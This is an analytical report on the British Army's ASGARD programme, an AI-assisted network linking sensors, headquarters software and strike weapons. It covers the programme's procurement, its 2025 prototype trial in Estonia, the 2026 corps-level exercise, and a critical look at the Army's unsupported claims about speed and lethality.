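# ASGARD: the British Army's AI-assisted targeting network

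## What the Army wanted from ASGARD, 2024 to early 2025

ASGARD is a British Army programme and the targeting network it builds. The network links the sensors that find a target, such as drones, to the software a headquarters uses to decide what to do about it, and then to the weapons that strike it. When the Ministry of Defence (2024) first asked companies for ideas, it called ASGARD "a software-defined, network enabled reconnaissance and strike complex". The name covers artificial intelligence, new radios and attack drones, together with the connections between them and the way soldiers and staff work with them.

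The British Army lists three new parts of ASGARD. The Dismounted Data System gives soldiers on foot, at company level and below, better voice and data links. The Dart 250 is a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it hits its target. The third part, a "mission support network", speeds up the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Soldiers tried a prototype in Estonia in May 2025.

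Two terms describe what the Army wanted. Recce-strike means linking reconnaissance directly to long-range weapons so that soldiers can quickly hit what they find, even far beyond the horizon. Sensor-to-shooter time is the time from detecting a target to engaging it.

### How the Army handled a distant target before

Infantry or a tank crew can fire at once on an enemy within reach of their own weapons. Soldiers call this direct fire. Anything further away is a job for artillery, rockets, drones or aircraft, and the person who spots the target rarely controls those. The trade publication Calibre Defence, in *Project ASGARD; the British Army's path to doubling lethality* (2025), describes what happens next. The report goes up the chain of command to a brigade, a division or a corps headquarters (a brigade has a few thousand soldiers, a division several brigades, a corps several divisions).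 Staff there "develop" the target, which means answering a series of questions:

- Which friendly weapons are in range, and would they have any effect? The most senior artillery officer advises on this.
- How much does the target matter? The commander sets the priorities. If the British 1st Division faced Russia's 1st Guards Tank Army, a single modern tank would rank low, because infantry and close-support artillery could deal with it. An enemy divisional headquarters, or the air defences around it, would rank high.
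- Would a strike harm civilians, and is it lawful? Staff estimate the collateral damage, and a legal adviser weighs it against the rules of engagement.
- Who else is using the airspace? A cell called the Joint Air Ground Integration Centre coordinates the strike with friendly aircraft.

Only then can the headquarters release a weapon such as the Army's tracked rocket launcher, the MLRS.

Much of the delay comes between the questions, when specialists who each have part of the information turn their chairs to explain to one another what is on their screens. Soldiers call this "swivel chairing". The Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a catalogue of problems for industry to solve, acknowledges that critical data sits in separate systems, applications and locations. It asks for tools that are faster than the current manual processes, and for an end to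 long, static targeting documents.

Other delays have less to do with software. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, gives the example of a radio signal that might come from an enemy headquarters. Direction-finding equipment can locate the transmitter, but its accuracy falls with distance, and an enemy can set up false transmitters. Unless the spot is remote and empty of people, staff will want a drone, an aircraft or a satellite to look at it, and other units will be asking for the same sensors. Staff from different commands then have to agree on a method, for example whether to jam an air defence radar or to provoke it into transmitting and destroy it. A mobile phone mast may serve both enemy drones and friendly civilians. Staff refer the most sensitive targets to ministers.

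Staff can do some of this work ahead of time. Tollast and colleagues distinguish deliberate targeting, in which staff identify and locate a target days or weeks in advance, from dynamic targeting, in which the target appears during operations or within a day of the strike. A slow headquarters can still strike a fixed target such as a bridge, but it loses the chance to hit a rocket launcher that fires and drives away.

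The public figures for the old pace are hard to reconcile because they measure different things. In July 2025 General Sir Roly Walker, the Chief of the General Staff and head of the Army, said of ASGARD: "What took hours, now takes minutes." The Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'* quotes him without specifying where the hours began and ended. A month earlier, in a speech that the British Army published as *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025* (2025), Walker had said that a corps headquarters took 16 minutes to engage an individual target before new software cut the time to four in a separate exercise. A year later, in the British Army's *Chief of the General Staff* (2026), he gave the old corps planning cycle as 72 hours and the old daily output as 24 targets. The planning cycle is not a sensor-to-shooter time, and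 the 16-minute figure, which is much closer to one, does not support the "hours" in Walker's July 2025 quotation.

### The example of Ukraine

Walker set out his plans in July 2024, soon after his appointment, in the speech printed in the British Army's *'Pulling the Future into the Present', RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2024* (2024). He argued that Britain, with its medium-sized army, should stop judging fighting power by troop numbers. His model was Ukraine, whose forces were combining cheap, expendable sensors and effectors with clever software. An effector is anything that acts on a target, such as a gun, missile, attack drone or jammer. He wanted a network that could connect any sensor to any effector, so that the Army would "sense twice as far, decide in half the time", and strike over double the distance with half as many munitions.

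In *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, issued in May 2025, the Ministry of Defence similarly credited Ukraine's early success in stopping the Russian advance to its ability to find, target and attack the enemy quickly and at scale.

Walker's premise was that in any foreseeable war, Russian troops would outnumber the British in their sector of NATO's plans. *Measuring Lethality*, another RUSI paper (Reynolds and Watling, 2026), notes that few people disputed this. Walker suggested that a British brigade on the defensive should be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, which has three divisions at full strength.

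It is less certain that faster targeting would do that. Calibre Defence points out that Russian forces in Ukraine have survived several deep strikes that looked disastrous at the time. Tollast and colleagues cite some evidence from Ukraine that hunting drone crews can draw surveillance away from more valuable targets such as supply depots, and they warn that fast strikes without coordination may wear an enemy down without defeating it. Reynolds and Watling write that better use of weapons multiplies what an army has but cannot make up for an absolute shortage of ammunition. Walker said in 2025 that if the Army fought only from tanks, helicopters and howitzers, then "no matter the wizardry of our digital targeting web, I reckon we lose".

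### Double, triple, tenfold

In the July 2024 speech Walker promised to double the Army's "fighting power" by 2027 and triple it by the end of the decade. Luke Pollard (2024), a defence minister, told Parliament that December that ministers fully supported the ambition. But in January 2025 Pollard (2025) said it was a principle to guide modernisation and that the Army had not tied it to specific programmes or purchases. ASGARD therefore began with no published target for how much it should contribute to the doubling.

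The third target came from the government's wider defence review. In June 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) committed the government to an Army "10x more lethal", and the Ministry later gave the period as ten years. Walker had spoken of fighting power, while the Review used the word lethality. Officials, MPs and journalists have since used the two terms more or less interchangeably.

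Official sources do define "lethality". In June 2025, Walker described it as the ability to project destructive force over an adversary while staying protected, and to keep doing so. He said two attack helicopters carry enough weapons for 16 kills from 16 kilometres away, and two more would raise that to 32. Spending the cost of two more helicopters on drones and one-way effectors to accompany the first pair would instead raise the total to more than 200 kills, from more than 50 kilometres. These totals are what the weapons could destroy if everything worked, and they do not take sensor-to-shooter time into account.

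These interpretations have no public baseline. When the MP Ben Obese-Jecty asked what metric the Ministry would use for the tenfold increase, Maria Eagle (2025), then the procurement minister, replied that lethality "will be judged by our ability to deter, fight, and win". She said the Ministry tracked combat power with internal models, including classified simulations, and that exercises had already shown shorter sensor-to-shooter times, but she gave no figures. When asked in a July follow-up for the starting level of each metric and the level that would count as success, Pollard (2025) referred back to Eagle's answer.

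The Review's own text made the position more awkward. According to Reynolds and Watling, it set the tenfold target and also recommended that someone determine how to measure lethality, which left open how its authors had arrived at ten. The two researchers propose a definition of their own: the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it takes casualties. That is easy to work out after a battle and hard to predict before one, so for planning purposes they split it into four measures:

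- overmatch, the proportion of British platforms that can threaten their intended targets;
- potential, which combines the probability of a kill, the ammunition carried and the rate of fire, adjusted for how quickly the unit acquires targets;
- endurance, how long a force can fight before it is spent;
- efficiency, the damage done for the cost of the munitions.

They did not calculate any of the four for the British Army because the necessary data is not public. The list is still useful for judging ASGARD. Faster targeting should raise potential, and better matching of weapons to targets should raise efficiency. ASGARD has no obvious benefit for endurance, and a force that shoots faster will run out of ammunition sooner. A tenfold cut in sensor-to-shooter time would be a real gain, but it would not make the force ten times as lethal.

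### The Digital Targeting Web and the £1 billion

ASGARD is the Army's contribution to the Digital Targeting Web, a larger plan to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. In the Ministry's standard example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. POST, Parliament's office for science and technology, describes the web as a series of interconnected systems, old and new. The Royal Navy contributes its Maritime Fighting Web, and the Royal Air Force contributes NEXUS, which passes information between aircraft and ground units.

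Britain began pursuing a similar idea, "Network Enabled Capability", more than twenty years ago, and one senior policymaker told Tollast and colleagues that current targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different". In *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, an October 2025 RUSI analysis, Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson observe that the web is neither a project nor a programme and so has no defined end state. They argue that this leaves the Ministry room to adapt but makes progress hard to judge, much the same difficulty as with lethality.

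The "more than £1 billion" that the Ministry announced in May 2025 is for this wider web and is not ASGARD's budget. The Strategic Defence Review repeated the figure, with the web due to be delivered in 2027. The two are easy to confuse because the Ministry's press release of July 2025 introduced ASGARD as "a pioneering digital targeting web" and mentioned the £1 billion further down. The UK Defence Journal's *British Army unveils lethal ASGARD targeting system* then presented the whole web, including the money, as the Army's plan. The Ministry's published figures for ASGARD's first purchases are far smaller.

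### From request to contracts

According to Walker, the Army talked about the idea in July 2024 and decided on it in August, and the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced it in October. The Ministry published its request for information on 8 October, with replies due by noon on 14 October. Companies could give ten-minute presentations, either in person at Army headquarters on 11 October or online on 21 October.

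The Ministry divided what it wanted into three groups, which it called "tents". The first was longer-range effectors for brigade- and division-level fighting well behind the enemy's front line. The second was a digital "operational memory" to help Britain's forward force in Estonia decide faster than an enemy could manoeuvre. The third was better networks, so that small units could spread out, stay in contact without relay stations, and exchange orders with British and NATO headquarters.

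The first purchase to become public was the drone. On 18 December 2024, the Ministry of Defence gave notice, in *713624450 One Way Effector (OWE)* (2024), of a two-year contract for Modini, a small company in Pewsey, at an estimated £7.5 million and without a competition. The ministry argued that only Modini could meet the requirements for payload, range, speed and terrain-following flight and still deliver in spring 2025, for deployment in Estonia that summer. It also said that the choice met a near-term need and would not determine what the armed forces bought in the longer run. The notice does not name the drone, but Rozouvan (2025), in *Global MilSatCom 2025*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, identifies it as the Dart 250.

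Press reports still quote the £7.5 million, but the eventual contract was smaller. The Ministry of Defence's *One Way Effector (OWE) Contract Award Notice* (2025) gives its value as about £4.5 million, with options for more drones and spares, and its date as 20 February 2025. The Army says the Dart 250 reaches three times as far as its existing rockets. The drone's 250-kilometre range is about three times the 80 kilometres of the older MLRS rockets, but only about one and a half times the 160 kilometres that Walker expected from the upgraded launcher.

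The Ministry bought the rest of ASGARD separately, under contracts it dates to January 2025. An Army spokesperson, citing "commercial sensitivities", declined to tell the trade outlet DSEI Gateway which companies had won them (*UK trials Asgard digital targeting web*, 2025), though several soon became known. The Ministry had hoped to field a first version, "Drop 1", in the first quarter of 2025. The prototype went to Estonia in May.

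## The prototype in Estonia, May 2025

The Army tried the prototype on Exercise Hedgehog, in which Estonia's forces and their allies practised repelling a Russian attack. The exercise involved 17,000 troops from 12 countries, more than 3,000 of them British, according to the British Army's *British and Estonian troops stronger together as Exercise Hedgehog ends* (2025). It ran from 9 to 24 May, according to Fiorenza's *British Army identifies land forces imperatives*.

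The 4th Light Brigade, which the Army keeps at high readiness in the UK to reinforce Estonia, led the British contingent. It travelled to Estonia in less than 48 hours and operated for the first time as a full part of the Estonian division. Two of its battlegroups fought from trenches in the forests of the south-east, against attackers who used blank ammunition and drones with simulated munitions. The battlegroup that Britain always keeps in Estonia trained more than 100 miles away, near Tapa, alongside tanks, Apache helicopters, Archer guns and rocket launchers. It had about 230 French troops with it.

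The Army did not mention ASGARD in its report on the exercise. Walker spoke about the trial in June, and the Ministry showed the system to journalists and companies in London on 16 July. Breaking Defense's *UK’s Project ASGARD plots next steps following live trials in Estonia* (2025) reports that Samsung smartphones connected 850 soldiers to the network. Even if all 850 were British, they would make up less than a third of the British force.

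Rozouvan (2025) reports in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* that a senior British officer at the London presentation said French and Estonian forces had also used the network. Breaking Defense describes more limited involvement, in which the allies could exchange voice and data with the British and "caught a glimpse" of what ASGARD could do.

### Phones and radios

The phones were part of the Dismounted Data System, or DDS. It gives a soldier a headset and a phone-like display that plugs into a radio. The display shows friendly positions and reported targets on a digital map. Other systems on the network keep this information up to date. In the British Army's *Scots soldiers test warfighting technology on defensive NATO exercise* (2026), Captain Lachlan Broad, who used the DDS on a later exercise, compares it to using a mobile phone and GPS.

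The Army needed new radios because Bowman, its existing system, dates from the 1990s and could not carry the data. As an interim measure, it bought radios made by the American company TrellisWare from BlackTree, a small British firm (Cranny-Evans, 2026, *BlackTree secures £46 million to bring Trellisware radios to British Army*). It bought around 800 of them (Rozouvan, *British Army purchased around 800 TrellisWare Technologies TSM waveform radios*).

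These radios form a mesh, a network with no central mast or base station. Each TrellisWare radio repeats what it receives at the same moment as its neighbours, so a message spreads outwards across the group. Unlike radios in many other networks, they don't have to work out a route for it. Nobody has to set up the network again when soldiers move or a radio fails. In theory, more than 800 radios can share one channel.

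Trees and distance still weaken the signal. At a conference in March 2025, Colonel Pete Brunton, who managed the Army's tactical communications programme, said the Army had bought masts taller than its existing 12-metre ones to lift antennas above the forest canopy. It had also bought reflectors that strengthen the signal in one direction and help hide the antenna from enemy sensors (Ebbutt, 2025, *British Army's Project Asgard network enhancements revealed*).

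The UK Ministry of Defence has published one modest finding from soldiers' use of the DDS in Estonia. Having information on a screen made them less distracted by loud noises on the battlefield, according to *Soldiers to get new AI capable radios, headsets and tablets*, the Ministry's February 2026 announcement of a larger purchase.

### One target's route through the network

Calibre Defence gives the fullest public account of how the software fitted together. Suppose a small drone films an enemy vehicle beyond the reach of the nearest troops.

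1. **Finding it.** A soldier flies the drone, for example a Parrot Anafi quadcopter. Altra, software from the German company Helsing, analyses the video and picks out the vehicle. It then produces a "cursor-on-target" message, a short text in an open standard format that gives the type of object and its location. Calibre Defence does not explain whether a soldier had to confirm the identification before the message went out.
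2. **Passing it on.** The message travels through ATAK, the map application on soldiers' phones, into Lattice, made by the American company Anduril. Lattice distributes it to the other programs that need it. Nobody has to retype the location or read it out over the radio.
3. **Choosing it.** Sitaware, from the Danish company Systematic, puts the vehicle on the headquarters map with everything else the force knows about. The commander uses that picture to decide what to attack and how.
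4. **Checking it.** The target moves to PRIISM, from the American company Research Innovations. PRIISM is a digital version of the Joint Air Ground Integration Centre, the cell that coordinates strikes with aircraft. It also handles the legal review, the estimate of collateral damage and the matching of weapon to target.
5. **Striking it.** For artillery, the order goes through FC BISA, the Army's fire control software, which CGI supplies. For Helsing's HX-2 attack drone, it goes through another Helsing program, Altra Strike.

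The fourth step is the least clear in public descriptions. Calibre Defence does not separate what PRIISM calculates from what the legal adviser decides. POST (2026) describes the wider Digital Targeting Web as decision support for human operators, which suggests that the software gathers the material and a person makes the judgement. In an announcement published by CDO Magazine as *Research Innovations (RII) Launches PRIISM Decision Advantage Platform for National Security Missions* (2023), Research Innovations promised that the platform would cut "thousands of hours of targeting coordination to mere minutes". This was marketing for a general product, well before the Army tried it in Estonia.

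Much of the time saving should therefore come from the handovers. Staff still have to answer the same questions about each target, but they no longer need to move information from one screen to another. If the main delay is waiting for a second drone to confirm what the first one saw, faster messages will help much less.

Walker counted 20 industry partners, and 17 attended the London event. Mind Foundry worked on artificial intelligence, and General Dynamics supplied the Bowman radios, which the force used alongside the new ones. Breaking Defense also lists Faculty, IBM, Oracle, Roke, Rowden and Esri, among others, but doesn't explain what each contributed to the prototype.

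At the July presentation, the Army described an aim that went well beyond these connections. Asked which platforms it had already linked, its representative did not answer the question, but told Rozouvan that "the challenge is any platform, any sensor, any nation". Tollast and colleagues wrote in 2026 that seamless links between any sensor, any decider and any effector were still more a guiding vision than a reality, even after the advances in Ukraine and the Iran war.

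### Which attack drones took part

ASGARD's own new weapon was the Dart 250, a one-way attack drone from Modini. *Growing British Army investment in drones seeing more programs launched* (Molinelli, 2025) gives its speed as more than 400 kilometres an hour. It follows the terrain at a height of 50 to 100 feet and can navigate when an enemy jams GPS. At 400 kilometres an hour, it would take about 37 minutes to reach its reported limit of 250 kilometres. Even if a headquarters approves a strike in two minutes, the drone could miss a vehicle that moves before it arrives. The Army describes the Dart 250 as a weapon against enemy infrastructure, which does not move.

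Breaking Defense reports that the exercise "did feature" the Dart 250, but not whether anyone launched one. The launcher's history gives some reason not to assume so. According to *PDA2* (2026), a UK Ministry of Defence contract notice, ASGARD bought one launcher from the Estonian company Threod in the 2024–25 financial year, then spent 2025 on mobility, safety and launch trials with the Army Trials Unit.

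Sources disagree about whether the HX-2 drone was used in Estonia. Calibre Defence writes that the network's messages guided HX-2s to specific targets and that the drone "was used to prosecute targets during Project ASGARD". Breaking Defense calls the equipment at Hedgehog limited and names only the Anafi and the Dart 250. Prus's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting* confirms that Helsing contributed the HX-2 to ASGARD, and Forces News' *Project Asgard* (2025) describes company footage of an HX-2 working with Altra, but neither places the drone in Estonia.

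A later Army statement also suggests that the HX-2 did not fly at Hedgehog. The British Army called 2 SCOTS, an infantry battalion, the first unit to experiment with loitering munitions (drones that can circle before they strike) on an exercise in Estonia in 2026. The same battalion had been at Hedgehog a year earlier. The Army uses such terms loosely, so the statement is not conclusive. Helsing probably connected the HX-2 to ASGARD's software and demonstrated it elsewhere rather than flying it at Hedgehog.

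### How much faster?

Officers and suppliers have made several claims about speed. Rich Drake, who runs Anduril's British and European business, makes the company's claim in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril UK demonstrates edge data mesh capability for British Army*. His claim follows a description of tests at Blandford, an Army base in Dorset, and on Griffin Lightning, another NATO exercise.

| Speaker | Claim | What it covers | Source |
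|---|---|---|---|
| General Walker, June 2025 | "10 times faster and 10 times further" than the year before | How 4th Light Brigade can act | British Army |
| Unnamed senior Army officer, 16 July 2025 | From "hours or even days" to "seconds or minutes" | The digital targeting chain | Rozouvan |
| General Walker, 20 July 2025 | From "hours" to "minutes" | The time to "see, decide, and strike" | Ministry of Defence |
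| Army spokesperson, July 2025 | "10 times faster and further" than 12 months before | All troops in the brigade, including French and Estonian allies | DSEI Gateway |
| Rich Drake, Anduril | "within seconds, not hours" | Decisions made with Anduril's software | Defence Industry Europe |

None of the speakers gave a method, a measured baseline or an error rate. Their claims are also too vague to check against one another. "Hours" to "minutes" could describe a fall from two hours to two minutes, which is a sixtyfold improvement, or from two hours to 50 minutes, which is less than threefold. "Days" to "seconds" would be a gain of several thousand times. A useful figure would come with the start and end points of the timing, the number and types of targets the brigade handled, and the number the system misidentified. Without that error count, a headquarters could look faster simply because it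 was approving more false targets.

"Further" raises a similar problem. If the new figure is the Dart 250's range, a tenfold increase implies that the brigade could previously reach about 25 kilometres. That is closer to the range of a gun than to the 80 kilometres of the Army's older rockets. The comparison may be fair for a light brigade with few long-range weapons, but the improvement comes from buying a drone and has little to do with software.

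It is also unclear which part of ASGARD produced the extra speed. The Army credits the mission support network, while DE&S, the Ministry's procurement arm, describes the DDS as the digital targeting system that turned hours into minutes. In the June 2025 speech, Walker also credited the Army's new training system with a 33 per cent cut in battlegroups' sensor-to-shooter time, so better training could explain some of a brigade's improvement over a year. Walker's recollection has also shifted. In June 2026, he told the same annual conference that he had promised the year before that ASGARD would help the Army "decide twice as quick".

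Major General Indrek Sirel, who commanded the Estonian division, said he was impressed by how quickly the idea had become equipment and by how eager the soldiers were to learn it. He said elements of ASGARD had "improved the performance of the Brigade" and helped make the division more efficient and more lethal. He also mentioned better situational awareness and faster data processing. His view deserves some weight because he had seen the system in use and did not work for the British Army. But he gave it in a video that the Ministry showed at its own event on 16 July, and he offered no measurements.

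### Objections from outside the programme

Calibre Defence, which thought that much of ASGARD made sense, raised four practical objections in July 2025.

Lattice and Sitaware seem to do some of the same work. Sitaware shows users a map and has underlying software that chooses how to send data and in which format. It can also reduce a force's radio transmissions to make the force harder to detect. Lattice also moves data between systems, and Anduril markets it as command-and-control software in its own right. Systematic says Sitaware was the Army's "digital command centre" during the ASGARD demonstration. In the prototype, the Army used Lattice to carry the data and Sitaware to display it. Calibre Defence thought some duplication was natural in an experiment but expected the Army to resolve it in the next version.

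Bandwidth was a harder problem, since most of the Army still used Bowman. The TrellisWare radios addressed this for the soldiers who had them. For the rest, Walker said in June 2025 that the Army had added AI to existing equipment, including Bowman, so that it sent smaller packets of data and prioritised targeting information. The network's design also helps, because if software close to the drone can recognise a vehicle, the radio needs to carry only a short message instead of the whole video. Staff who want to watch the video will still need the bandwidth.

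Russian jamming could cut the links altogether, and Calibre Defence could not see how ASGARD would work without them. A senior Army officer gave a partial answer, telling Rozouvan that Ukraine's experience of Russian electronic warfare was central to the choice of waveform, the way the radios encode and share their signal. Helsing claims that its HX-2 is "immune" to electronic warfare because its onboard software can find the target again without a data link. Even if that is true, it protects the drone only after launch. ASGARD would still need working links to send the first sighting to a headquarters and the strike order back.

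The Army and the Ministry have not said in their announcements whether anyone jammed the network at Hedgehog. *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over ‘exceptionally vulnerable' networks* (Rozouvan, 2025) cites a defence source who said British soldiers in Latvia had faced almost daily electronic attacks from across the Russian border that year. Brigadier Jamie Balfour, the Ministry's head of digital strategy, called the forces' data and the networks that carry it ‘exceptionally vulnerable’ and said the Ministry was doing significant work to protect both.

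The last objection was that the prototype could shorten the time to find and approve a target, but the brigade still had few weapons to fire at it. Calibre Defence doubted that the Dart 250 would make up for the shortage of shorter-range weapons and saw no evidence that ASGARD had tried to buy others in quantity. The government had promised £6 billion for munitions and six new factories, though all three services would share the money. Army officials told Breaking Defense that they were studying "factory-to-foxhole" supply chains that could deliver thousands of weapons in wartime. By June 2026 Walker was making much the same point as the critics, saying that a corps using ASGARD's software was "limited only by the munitions" available.

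### What "fielded" meant in 2025

In June 2025 Walker said that the Army had proved the idea "to a point with an MVP", or minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can use and learn from. Some official statements from that year were less careful and give the impression that ASGARD was already in regular service. In July, for example, Walker said that the system "now sits at the heart of our Forward Land Forces in Estonia", meaning the troops Britain commits to Estonia's defence.

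The British Army and the Ministry both called the equipment sent to Estonia a prototype. The Army did deploy it in 2025, in the sense that soldiers carried it and used it in the field, but only part of one brigade had it. In a notice on Contracts Finder (2026), the Ministry refers to DDS equipment it had earlier bought under ASGARD for "elements" of 4th Light Brigade. Colonel Brunton had said in March 2025 that the network equipment would be delivered to Estonia later that year.

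The Dart 250, which the Ministry had wanted in Estonia by the summer of 2025, was further behind. In February 2026 the Ministry awarded Threod a contract worth about £5 million for more launchers, which the first drone detachments needed in order to reach "Minimum Deployable Capability".

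## From brigade prototype to corps headquarters, July 2025 to 2026

On 20 July 2025, eight weeks after the exercise in Estonia ended, the Ministry of Defence announced that it would fund a second phase of ASGARD, aimed at divisions and corps, but did not give an amount. Three days later, the procurement minister said in a written answer that a corps-level test would follow between April and June 2026, according to Army Technology's *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026* (2025).

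In Estonia, much of the effort went into radios and phones so that soldiers spread through a forest could report what they saw. The problem is different at a corps headquarters, which already receives plenty of reports from the divisions and brigades below it, as well as satellite images and intelligence. Better radios at the front would only add more material, so the staff need software that brings it together and picks out what matters.

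The Ministry of Defence divides targeting into "Sense" (finding the target), "Decide" (choosing what to do about it) and "Effect" (acting). *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025), the tender notice for the second phase, covers only the "Decide" part. Officials did not wait for results from Estonia before announcing the purchase. The procurement history attached to a later notice, *Design Systems Intrgation Partner (DSIP)* (2026), dates the first public notice to 23 May 2025, the day before Exercise Hedgehog ended.

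### The list of approved suppliers

DDAD is a framework, a list of companies that have passed a first competition and agreed general terms. When the Army wants something, it holds a shorter competition among the companies on the list. It can describe a problem or a scenario instead of specifying a product. Officials then score the answers on quality and price and award the highest scorer a "call-off" contract. The Ministry can reopen the list to new companies at any time. It planned for the framework to last four years, with two more optional years.

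The framework has five lots, or categories:

- **Data integration:** connecting separate sources of data, and checking and cataloguing what comes out of them.
- **Accelerators:** machine-learning models, including ready-trained ones, and the tools to run them.
- **Applications:** platforms for building programs and updating them quickly.
- **Edge storage and compute:** computers that can work near the fighting, where the connection to a central system is weak or keeps dropping.
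- **Services:** training, technical advice and small trial projects.

Each company could bid for at most two lots. The Ministry planned to take 14 bidders into the final round for accelerators, the lot with most of the artificial intelligence, and seven for each of the other lots. Open and modular design counted for a tenth of the first-round marks, which will matter if the Army wants to replace one company's program without rebuilding the rest.

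The Ministry of Defence had hoped to choose the winners in November 2025 but did not do so until 9 January 2026. Its award notice (Ministry of Defence, 2026) named 26 suppliers, six of them on two lots. The Ministry counted 14 as small or medium-sized British firms and gave their share as 50 per cent, but 14 out of 26 is 54 per cent. The individual entries in the notice mark only 11 companies as small or medium-sized.

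The notice does not show which company is on which lot, but most of them are known for a particular kind of work:

- Anduril and Systematic supplied the software that carried and displayed data in the prototype. Telicent also sells software for combining data.
- Research Innovations makes PRIISM, which coordinated strikes in the prototype.
- Helsing, Faculty and Mind Foundry specialise in artificial intelligence, as do smaller firms such as Oxford Dynamics.
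- Oracle and BT provide computing and networks on a large scale, and Antillion makes rugged computers for use in the field.
- Rowden, Roke and QinetiQ are engineering companies that can make other firms' products work together. Deloitte, CACI, Cognizant and Atos sell consulting and IT services.

The list also includes Leonardo and Tekever, which are better known for sensors and drones. Palantir is absent, although Tollast and colleagues describe its Maven Smart System as the tool the American military uses to manage its targets.

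The Ministry can spend at most £180 million before VAT across DDAD's five lots in the core period, and it has not promised to spend any of it. The tender notice lists £180 million beside every lot, but it gives the same figure as the total for the whole framework and states that lots may share their value. The award notice calls the sum a ceiling and enters a nominal £1 against each supplier. Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, put DDAD's value at up to £900 million by counting £180 million for each of the five lots.

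### Radios from BlackTree, integration from Rowden

BlackTree, which had supplied the radios for the prototype, won the larger of two contracts that the Ministry published in early 2026. The order for the Dismounted Data System was worth £46.3 million, with options that could raise it to £86.1 million. It did not include headquarters software or go through DDAD. The Ministry of Defence (2026) placed it under a separate heading, Project EXPANSE, and included equipment for generating power in the field. In its press release the Ministry promised "thousands" of radios, headsets and tablets, with deliveries starting in September 2026 and ending in 2027. The contract notice gives no quantities, so outsiders cannot work out what it costs to equip a soldier.

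Rowden designed the DDS for an earlier project that has since run late, and the Ministry owns the design. According to the Ministry of Defence (2025), delivering the system required Rowden's continued support, under a contract worth about £4 million. According to the Ministry of Defence's *TacNet Design and Integration Partner* (2026), officials had chosen the DDS for all the Army's Light Force brigades, not just the one that tried it in Estonia.

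Rowden also won the most important contract for the corps phase. On 26 February 2026 the Ministry of Defence awarded it £4.268 million of work under DDAD to integrate ASGARD Decide, the programme's decision-support software for headquarters. Rowden's job is to design how parts from several companies fit together, connect them, and build and test the result, while the Ministry keeps overall control. If the Army keeps both Lattice and Sitaware, whose functions overlapped in the prototype, Rowden will have to help decide what each one does.

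The core of this contract ran for less than five weeks, to 31 March 2026, with an option to extend it to March 2027. The £4.268 million figure may include the optional year, since the core period is so short, but the notice does not specify. It also does not list the products that Rowden has to connect to assemble ASGARD Decide, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 26 suppliers' programs the system includes. The Ministry wrote that it would release nothing more because further detail would risk national security and expose sensitive technical dependencies.

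### Arrcade Strike, May 2026

The corps test, Exercise Arrcade Strike, took place in May 2026 on disused platforms at Charing Cross Underground station in London. The headquarters involved was the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps (ARRC), which the British Army leads for NATO. According to the Army's magazine, Soldier (2026), the ARRC had recently taken control of the Army's 1st and 3rd Divisions and almost all the Army's brigades, and this was its first exercise since then.

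Arrcade Strike was a command post exercise, in which a headquarters practises planning and giving orders. The staff planned for a fictional war in 2030 involving around 100,000 personnel. Such an exercise can show how quickly staff work, but not whether the weapons would have hit the right targets.

The Army chose the tunnels because Russian missiles can strike a conventional command post within minutes after it is detected. Soldiers drove the equipment across London in unmarked vans at 1:30 am, then brought it in on an engineering train. Up to 500 staff worked on the exercise and processed more than ten terabytes of data a day, according to the British Army's *Deep Underground*. That figure covers everything the headquarters handled, so it indicates how much sorting there was to do but is little evidence of how well ASGARD did it.

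ASGARD Decide takes data that staff would normally open on several different terminals, puts it in one place and uses AI to sort and analyse it. This is a direct answer to the "swivel chairing" that slowed headquarters before. Soldier mentions three uses:

- An intelligence analyst in the fires cell, which plans long-range strikes, can reduce 1,000 images of high-value enemy targets to "the 20 that matter".
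- Staff can time precision missiles to coincide with electronic attacks.
- The corps commander can get a quicker assessment of the damage from a strike.

The magazine adds that the software can turn days of staff work into hours. These are the Army's own descriptions, and they come without test results. The image figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the 980 rejected images showed something the commander would have wanted to hit, and an analyst who looks only at the remaining 20 cannot know that. Members of the ASGARD team also sat beside the staff officers and showed them how to use the software, so a headquarters working alone might be slower.

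General Walker made larger claims in June. He told the annual land warfare conference that a corps planning cycle that used to take 72 hours "can" now take one, and that ASGARD would let a corps strike ten times as many targets in a day. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026) relays both figures from Business Insider. A tenfold increase on Walker's starting point of 24 targets a day would be 240. The one-hour figure sounds like a best case rather than an average, and he did not say how staff had measured it. The two multiples are compatible because a headquarters that plans 72 times as fast will not strike 72 times as many targets if it runs short of munitions, the limit Walker named.

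He also said that ASGARD changes every eight to 12 weeks. At that rate, the version the staff used in May would have been replaced at least twice by December, so any careful measurement would have to specify which version was tested.

The Army used the exercise to introduce a new unit, 9 Deep Recce Strike Brigade, whose job is to find and destroy distant targets for the corps. It commands surveillance drones, rockets with a range of up to 150 kilometres and one-way attack drones with a range of up to 600 kilometres, more than double that of the Dart 250. The Army said it still needs to invest in more rocket launchers, munitions and attack drones, and in a complete digital network. It wants the corps to be fully capable by 2030 and plans to rehearse the underground headquarters in Britain and elsewhere in Europe over the next two years.

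### The brigade in Estonia and Kenya

Work with soldiers on the ground continued during the corps phase. In 2026 infantry from 2 SCOTS took the DDS to Estonia on Exercise Spring Storm 26, where they formed the main battlegroup and defended an area in the south-east, within 25 kilometres of the Russian border. Captain Lachlan Broad told the British Army that soldiers also used the DDS to plan their movements, and that sensors could now plot an approaching enemy "quite accurately", letting the battalion single out a target and choose a weapon. His account suggests that soldiers took to the equipment readily, but it includes no times or error rates.

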